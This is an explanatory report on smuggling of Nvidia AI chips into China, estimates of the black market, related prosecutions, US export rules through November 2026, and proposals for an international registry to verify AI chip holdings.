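This largely removes the problem of the weakest supplier, because a buyer who is refused has almost nowhere else to get comparable chips. But Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, resellers and data-centre operators in many countries, and any of these companies can divert them.

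American police also can't act everywhere that American licensing law applies. Because Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar list, allies help mainly through their own laws. Under US pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to export or transship advanced American AI chips, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers about where servers are going. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Singapore's police have charged four people and four companies with such fraud.

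### From October 2022 to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced general controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the controls. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence for them. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

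In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were then unsure which parts still applied.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its rules on chip exports to China in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of normally refusing them. An exporter may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the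 chips remotely.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, with an exception for approved organisations.

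The rule also covers remote access. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips that these customers use. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one towards the threshold.

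An ordinary catch-all control depends on what the exporter knows, which gives companies some reason not to ask questions. To counter this, BIS requires exporters to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's start to get a licence, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

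### Smuggling, licensed sales and rental

China also gets American computing power without smuggling. US chipmakers have approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, according to congressional records described in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100. If most of the approved chips are H200s and buyers receive all of them, these sales would probably supply more computing power than smugglers did through 2025.

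Chinese companies also rent chips abroad without bringing them into China. The Korea Times cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home.

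American rules generally permitted this kind of rental before November 2026. But BIS now maintains that exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has advised companies that read the old rule more narrowly to report themselves. Some rentals that companies thought were legal may therefore still lead to enforcement cases, though Morrison Foerster's lawyers call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

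### Estimating the black market

The most detailed public estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. It covers chips and servers physically smuggled into China through the end of 2025 and excludes rental. It measures them in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100, because newer chips are much more powerful than older ones.

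Epoch AI first added up the known allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the suspicions about Megaspeed for about 111,000, together roughly nine-tenths of the total. The smallest of the other ten cases involved a college student with six chips, and the largest involved about 10,000 chips.

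Some of the alleged shipments may not have reached China, and investigators have presumably missed others. Epoch AI's diversion model adjusts for both. It discounts the allegations for errors in reporting and for doubts about individual cases, and even allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. It then divides the result by an assumed detection rate:

estimated total = detected smuggling that reached China / share of smuggling detected

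Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect, is about 25 percent. Its 90 percent interval is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. If investigators had detected 150,000 H100-equivalents that arrived, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at an 80 percent detection rate, 600,000 at 25 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

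Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, of which authorities detect about 25 percent and 33 percent respectively. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable for a large scheme with years of invoices, but less so for a trader who sells a few dozen chips a month.

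Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year and 20 to 200 in 2025. It generally assumes that each sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months when the United States restricted the H20. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling.

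Epoch AI then combined the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. It also compared its results with two other estimates, one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from the newsletter *ChinaTalk*.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion model | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
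| Epoch AI, resale model | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| *ChinaTalk* | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 only | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |

At the combined median of 660,000, smuggled chips account for about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, they would supply most of China's computing power.

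CNAS and Epoch AI differ less on the number of chips smuggled in 2024, which CNAS put at about 136,000 and Epoch AI at about 169,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from their assumptions about the mix of chips. CNAS assumed that about 67 percent were of the H100's generation and Epoch AI assumed about 83 percent, with older and weaker chips making up the rest.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and *ChinaTalk* projected the CNAS figure forward. Epoch AI's two models also share some cases. Their combined interval is narrower than either model's own, partly because averaging lets high and low errors cancel out. If both models are wrong in the same direction, the errors won't cancel and the real uncertainty is wider.

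Public records document only a tiny part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in half a year of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions. C4ADS expects the true volume to be much larger, because it counted only chips named in the records.

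According to Outlook India, the technology news site *The Information* reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is more than the total in Epoch AI's twelve cases. *The Information* also linked Megaspeed to the network, but Reuters could not verify the allegations.

### Malaysia's missing exports

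Trade statistics offer another check, like the OPCW's comparison of chemical imports and exports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well, because only the exporter has much reason to lie. The exporter has to hide the servers from Malaysian and American officials, but the importer can declare them because selling restricted chips is not illegal in China. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that smugglers had falsely declared as electrical components, a practice that would produce this kind of gap.

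Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia has a large server industry. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month.

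The two countries may also classify the same goods differently or leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone. The gap between the Malaysian and Chinese figures is therefore a good reason to look at individual shipments, but it does not show how many restricted chips went to China. It also should not be added to Epoch AI's total, because some of the same servers may be in both. Malaysia's imports are just as hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, which could mean new data centres, more smuggling or both.

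### Megaspeed's uncounted chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia servers and rented their computing power to customers including the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for.

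As with uranium missing from a plant's accounts, the shortfall does not prove diversion. Some chips might have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Megaspeed might have resold others legally. The import records could also contain errors. But a gap of more than a third is large, and Megaspeed should be able to show where the chips are if it still has them.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was no evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia said its internal review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company at the centre of the case has since announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. An audit could settle whether chips were diverted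 if independent inspectors physically checked the machines.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

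Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Investigations into the company and six other people continue. Singapore's prime minister said the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia had not entered the country. As with Khan's sales through Dubai, the paperwork and the goods were in different places, and no single government could easily check both.

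In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other entities to its Entity List, which bars companies from receiving controlled technology without a licence. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing omitted the usual wording that extends such a ban to foreign-made goods. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever it was made. As of mid-November, prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed.

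### Super Micro and other prosecutions

The largest criminal case concerns servers from Super Micro, a California company that builds machines around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 and involved about $2.5 billion worth of technology.

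The indictment describes a company in Southeast Asia that ordered far more servers than it could store or use. Brokers then allegedly sent most of them to China. When a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, Sun allegedly helped set up dummy machines in place of the missing servers.

The $2.5 billion figure covers all sales to the Southeast Asian company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the total arrived there. Epoch AI therefore used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

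Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. His plea does not establish whether Liaw and Chang are guilty or how many servers reached China. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant. After an independent review, the company said its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

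Other cases are at different stages:

| Case | Allegation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: Sun | Part in the $2.5 billion scheme | Guilty plea; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Super Micro: Liaw | Same scheme | Denies the charges |
| Super Micro: Chang | Same scheme | Charged; has not appeared in court |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million worth of servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore | Charged in October 2026 |
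| Several people in Taiwan | 74 servers, worth about $40 million | Charged in August 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Suspected diversion | Criminal investigation; on the Entity List |

In a joint statement in November, the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

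Several of these cases suggest that checks after the sale are weak. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept inspections. But GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who benefit from selling more, often do the checking. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

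Nvidia has since told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and will require some data centres abroad to use a tool that verifies each chip's location. The halt in shipments should make smuggling harder, but it also hurts honest customers in those countries, and smugglers may move to countries with looser rules.

### Supply, price and Chinese production

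Export controls have failed to keep chips from many individual buyers but have probably limited the total number that get through. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Controls are probably not the only reason for the gap, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

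Black-market prices suggest that restricted chips are still scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many. The markup varies, however. In one case, chips that cost about $50 million sold for at least $103 million, while another seller sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a markup of only 28 percent. A rich company that needs the best chips can probably afford that markup.

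A partial shortage of AI chips also does less damage than the missing rotating parts did to Libya's centrifuge programme, because a data centre with half the chips it ordered can still do useful work. Export controls are therefore more likely to leave Chinese developers with less computing power than to stop a project altogether.

The delay also depends on how quickly China can make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Controls on memory and chipmaking tools therefore probably hold back Chinese production more than controls on finished chips do.

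Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that bans on finished chips help Chinese rivals by protecting them from American competition and forcing them to innovate. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is plausible, since a company that can't buy from Nvidia may become a loyal customer of Huawei. However, China's government has itself discouraged purchases of American chips to support domestic makers, although it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. This weakens Huang's argument, because lifting American controls would not necessarily bring Nvidia's Chinese customers back.

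### Detection, blame and recovery

Officials have usually detected large schemes too late, when the servers can already be running in China. In the Super Micro case, charges came almost two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began. In the Megaspeed case, the Entity List decision came about a year and a half after the joint inspection.

Malaysian customs officers stopped some shipments in time. They seized 72 servers in June 2026, before the 30 in October. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the two seizures came to about 800 chips, equal to about 0.3 percent of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025.

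Investigators have done better at identifying those responsible, at least outside China. They have named brokers, front companies and sellers, and have used company records to trace earlier deals. Chinese buyers face much less risk. Some universities even disclosed their purchases in public procurement records, so researchers learned who had the chips, but American prosecutors had no practical way to reach those universities.

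The controls have not recovered any of these chips from China. No agreement obliges China to declare them or give them up, and American officials can't inspect Chinese data centres the way inspectors examined factories in Iraq. But smuggled chips lose their advantage as better ones come out, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades. Buyers who want to keep up have to go back to the smugglers, and each new order gives investigators another chance to catch them.

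## What would a universal declaration regime for AI chips need?

A universal declaration regime would require every country that joined, including China and the United States, to declare its AI chips. Most proposals for one rely on a chip registry, a record of who holds each AI chip and where.

### The registry and its inspectors

The usual design tracks each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The maker gives the chip a unique identifier and reports its sale to an international body. The holder reports where the chip is and gives notice before passing it on. The body compares the two sets of reports, and inspectors visit data centres to check whether the declared chips are there.

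Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, identifies the necessary checks by asking how someone could cheat at each stage. A factory might make more chips than it reports, so inspectors would monitor its machines, its purchases of materials and the goods leaving its gates. A data centre might secretly transfer some of its chips, so inspectors would ask to see chips with randomly chosen identifiers. To stop the operator from claiming that it had just shipped missing chips elsewhere, each site would have to keep every chip for a minimum period. Inspectors would also watch the destruction of old chips. Baker takes most of these methods from nuclear arms control and uses them to show that chip accounting is feasible, but does not recommend that governments adopt this exact system.

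Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think it could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected.

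Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. An international technical body would have to approve each move. A broken chip would count as a working one until that body had certified its destruction. The treaty would also ban the largest training runs (the computations that produce AI models) and restrict some AI research.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on how a country could prove what its chips are computing without revealing its data. The chips, or new equipment in the data centre's network, would produce a kind of digital fingerprint of the code and data. The countries would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, which would check that the data matched the fingerprint and that the computation followed the rules, without showing either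 side the other's data. National intelligence agencies would double-check whether each country had declared all its sites.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how ready they are. On-site inspections of data centres could use existing methods. A registry and software to check a chip's location need engineering work but no fundamental research. Meters that count a chip's calculations still need such research, as do proofs of how someone trained a model. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and nobody has tested these mechanisms together.

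| Proposal | Purpose | Chips covered | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Show that countries could verify rules on large-scale training | Cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them | IAEA safeguards, US–Soviet missile treaties |
| Scher and colleagues | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, US–Soviet missile treaties, Chemical Weapons Convention |
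| Harack and colleagues | Verify many kinds of AI agreement | Left to negotiation, including older chips and gaming chips | Civilian nuclear trade, 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty |
| Ansari | Rate the readiness of each mechanism | Advanced AI chips | IAEA safeguards, Chemical Weapons Convention, banking rules |

The proposals disagree about where to put the checking equipment. Baker relies on features built into the chips. Harack and colleagues accept features that some chips already have, but doubt that makers could add new ones quickly, because chip designs are secret and new chips take years to replace old ones. They think countries might develop and install equipment elsewhere in the data centre within several months. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors on site, and would move small clusters into larger facilities to leave fewer places to inspect. Harack and colleagues assume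 that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites, so the checks they propose would have to work at small sites too.

Aaron Scher is an author of both the MIRI draft and the Oxford report, and Ansari draws on Baker's work, so the similarities between the four proposals are not independent findings.

### A balance with 3,000 chips missing

Suppose that makers report shipping 106,000 AI chips to a country since the registry began. The country declares 100,000 in use, 2,000 in transit and 1,000 scrapped:

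106,000 − 100,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 = 3,000 unexplained chips

The gap is 2.8 percent of the chips shipped. At a plutonium plant, a gap of that size could come from measurement error, but people can count chips exactly. Either a record is wrong or the missing chips are somewhere the country has not declared.

Inspectors could first compare serial numbers to identify the 3,000 missing chips. The makers' records would show the first buyer of each. If most had gone to one company, inspectors could ask it for resale contracts, shipping papers and access to its warehouses. If they had gone to hundreds of buyers, late paperwork would be a more likely explanation. Inspectors could also ask whether any chips had gone back to the maker for repair or appeared in another country's register. They would need to check the declared figures too, by confirming that the 2,000 chips in transit arrived and that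 someone witnessed the destruction of the 1,000 scrapped ones.

Some of the missing chips might be held legally. Under the MIRI draft, 3,000 H100s could be split among 188 separate clusters of 16 or fewer, and nobody would have to register them. This exemption spares small owners from registering but makes it harder to account for every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips, and ask members only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales.

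How much the gap matters depends on what the treaty forbids. By the MIRI researchers' figures, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach the draft's limit on training, so 3,000 would take about four. If the limit were 100 times higher, those 3,000 chips would need more than a year. A treaty would therefore need its own version of the IAEA's significant quantity, and would have to revise it as AI methods improved.

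A dishonest government could also close the balance on paper by declaring 103,000 chips in use. Inspectors would then have to find out whether all of them existed. If a share m of the declared chips is missing and inspectors pick n at random, their chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 3,000 of 103,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check 78 chips for a 90 percent chance of finding a problem. If 100 were missing, they would need to check about 2,400. Baker uses the same reasoning to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year in a worldwide system. This method works only if operators cannot copy a missing chip's identifier onto another chip.

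Even an accurate balance leaves out chips sold before the registry began and chips from makers that do not report. A gap can also appear in the wrong country's accounts. If smugglers take a chip from Malaysia to China, the makers' records still place it in Malaysia, so the gap appears there. China's accounts would balance as long as nobody there declared the chip. The balance also does not show who uses the declared chips, or for what.

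### Which weapons-era lessons apply to chips?

Serial numbers make the IAEA's accounting methods work better for chips than for uranium. They also help match declarations. Matching worked for the OPCW when governments reported each transfer separately, and a registry would require such reporting for every chip.

The supplier groups' main lesson is that control is easiest when there are few sellers, and it applies especially well to AI chips because they have few makers. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, according to Ansari. An ordinary workshop, like the Malaysian machine shop to which Khan's network could send its manuals, cannot make an H100.

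But all the important makers would have to report. If Huawei did not, China's balance would omit the chips China makes for itself. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to join a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The advantage of having few makers may also be temporary. Ansari roughly estimates that it could erode by about 2032 or last until about 2036, while the most demanding on-chip mechanisms could take six to eight years or more to develop and spread.

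Nuclear inspectors look for physical traces, a method that is much weaker for chips. Laboratory tests on plutonium and waste exposed North Korea's false declaration, but a chip emits no distinctive radiation and leaves no telltale particles. The nearest substitutes are electricity use and heat. At about 700 watts each, 3,000 H100s would draw about 2.1 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Agencies also cannot tell AI training from a large climate simulation by electricity use alone, and a chip in a warehouse uses no electricity.

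Inspectors would therefore depend even more on outside tips. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigations began. In Iraq, the IAEA had special powers after the Gulf War.

AI chips have many civilian uses, which makes them more like industrial chemicals than plutonium. Inspectors would have to rely on thresholds and random samples, as the OPCW does. They could not treat every undeclared chip as evidence of wrongdoing, as inspectors in Iraq could with undeclared items. Gaming chips add to the problem because the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Harack and colleagues note that excluding weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out but would leave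 a lot of AI work outside it.

The number of inspections may still be manageable. Baker compared about 2,900 IAEA inspections a year with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres, only some of which held advanced AI chips. Interrupting data centres for inspections might cost 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear inspections. Baker calls these estimates extremely rough, and the number of data centres has probably grown since they were made in 2023.

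Weapons inspection relies on the assumption that whoever runs a weapons programme also holds the equipment, and rental weakens that assumption. Iraq and Libya needed their centrifuges at home. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, and a registry could record the location of every chip correctly without naming the company. To find the user, inspectors would need customer records or the kind of proof that Harack and colleagues propose. They would also need to act quickly, because the company can copy the finished model anywhere, and taking the chips away later would not recover it. Investigators faced the same difficulty with the Khan network's electronic files.

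AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so a hidden stock of them matters less over time than hidden plutonium does. But slow reporting does more harm, because a diverted chip could do much of its useful work during a delay as long as the OPCW's. The MIRI draft's 90-day updates and advance notice of transfers suit chips better.

But chips remain dangerous as they age. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, the 3,000 missing chips could do what would have taken 81,000 at the start. The MIRI draft restricts AI research partly to stop this decline.

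Chips sold before the registry began would pose the same problem inspectors faced in South Africa and North Korea, where they had to check a first declaration against years of earlier activity. Chips would be easier in one respect, because most of the sales are recent and commercial. Scher and colleagues propose starting with the sales records of chip makers and server companies, then using interviews, satellite images, rewards for owners who come forward and protection for whistleblowers.

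Their schedule has clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents registered on the first day, those of about 1,000 by day 10 and those of about 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take until the second year to register, but the treaty text allows only 120 days, which looks unrealistic for them.

Smuggled chips would be the hardest to bring into the regime, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them in China. Holders would hide them if declaring them meant losing them. The MIRI draft removes one reason to hide chips by letting owners keep them under monitoring. A promise not to punish past smuggling would remove another, but would also reward people who broke the law.

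### Steps that need no treaty

Companies and governments could start checking chip locations without an international registry. In the method that Ansari rates as closest to use, a trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km from the server.

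A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to rule out Hong Kong, about 2,500 km away, but not to distinguish Johor from Singapore, just across a narrow strait. Several servers would give a better estimate. Ansari reports that the researchers Brass and Aarne found that a few dozen servers could support a worldwide system, which would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Location checks would make it harder to declare that a server is going to Malaysia and then send it to China. Nvidia's plan to make some data centres abroad verify their chips' locations is a step towards this. But the method only works while the chip is switched on and connected and its key remains secret. Scher and colleagues add that owners of existing chips could refuse to install the software. A location check also cannot show who is renting the chip.

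Ansari recommends that governments start agreeing on registry standards now, including how to identify chips and what to record about them. Harack and colleagues want governments to expand their tracking of chips and chipmaking equipment, alone or in small groups. Neither step requires China and the United States to trust each other. But if each country builds its own register in its own format, inspectors might later struggle with mismatched records, as the OPCW does with chemicals.

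A registry covering both countries would need an agreement between them. Scher and colleagues propose a staged plan. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then exchange confidential yearly statements about their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Binding limits and inspections would come later. The plan builds on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricted AI control over nuclear weapons, a much narrower subject than chip holdings.

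The MIRI researchers acknowledged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to halt AI development. A registry without a halt would require less of both governments, so it might be possible sooner.

Baker favours starting with a limited system, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. However, later improvements may need each country's separate consent, as the Additional Protocol did, so Baker wants the first agreement to include powers that members can expand later. The MIRI draft, for example, lets the technical body's director change some thresholds immediately for 30 days. Keeping a change in force after that requires the agreement of both the United States and China.

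### Secrecy, security, sovereignty and unequal access

Companies and governments may fear that inspectors will steal data or software. Baker replies that countries have accepted similar risks before. Nuclear inspectors work near secret centrifuge designs, and American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads under covers that hid their shape. An inspector can check a serial number without reading anything on the chip. The objection is much stronger against checks on what chips compute, because the technology that would protect the data is not ready to use at the scale those checks would require.

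A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. This concern clearly applies to the MIRI draft, which would bring chips together partly to make them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. However, their 1991 treaty let them suspend almost all its checks while dispersing their forces in a crisis. A similar exception in a chip agreement would reassure armed forces but give a cheating government a chance to hide chips. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location.

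An off-switch makes a registry's sovereignty problem more serious. Some proposals would let an outside authority disable a chip that was in the wrong country or had no valid licence. Ansari expects many countries to refuse, because a few chip-producing states would have power over equipment that others had bought. The IAEA can ask to inspect a reactor but cannot turn it off. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, though nobody has worked out in detail how this would work. A registry that only records chips avoids this dispute, but it leaves enforcement to diplomacy and sanctions.

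Countries with few chips might also see the system as a way to keep them behind. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. The council could add members. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who has power over AI and lets the council act quickly. Countries without a vote may see it as a supplier group that also inspects them.

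The nuclear negotiations suggest that American and Chinese data centres would have to follow the same declaration rules as everyone else's. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and Baker reports that the nuclear powers' offer to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants was critical in easing those worries. However, equal inspection would not give poorer countries more chips.

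### Why would a country join?

A country that cannot buy advanced chips has little reason to declare the ones it has, especially any that were smuggled. The NPT dealt with a similar problem by offering access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards. The MIRI draft offers a comparable bargain for chips. Members would normally get approval to buy from one another, while non-members would normally be refused.

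The value of this offer depends on what a country could get without joining. Let q be the chance that suppliers keep their promise. If they break it, the country falls back on the chips it could get as an outsider. The expected gain from joining is then:

q × (chips available to members − chips available to outsiders)

Suppose a country could get 100,000 chips as a member and 40,000 as an outsider, through smuggling and its own factories. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that suppliers will keep their promise, its expected gain from joining is 30,000 chips. If its factories improve and it could get 80,000 without joining, the expected gain falls to 10,000. The gain also has to outweigh the loss of secrecy. Better enforcement of export controls would therefore make a registry more attractive, and growth in Chinese chip production would make it less so. Repeated changes in American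 rules since 2022 may also have made countries less confident that suppliers will keep their promise.

The United States would find it difficult to offer China access to AI chips as a reward for declaring the ones it has. Harack and colleagues think countries could already verify agreements to share AI chips, but only if the supplier could tolerate the risk of misuse. American controls try to limit how much computing power China has, whether or not China declares it. If declaring chips earned China the right to buy more, the United States would have to loosen that limit in return for knowing where the chips were. Its current conditions for H200 sales do not require China to declare what it holds.

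The bargain would suit countries such as Malaysia and Brazil better. Since November 2026, an American rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to either country, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. One American worry is that the chips will be sent on to other countries. A reliable national register would address this, so the United States could offer easier licensing in return without strengthening its main rival.

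A country might also join the regime, buy large numbers of chips and then leave. The MIRI draft treats this as a greater danger with chipmaking equipment than with chips, because a factory can keep producing for many years. Equipment sales, even between members, would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China, and the council could limit total chip production.

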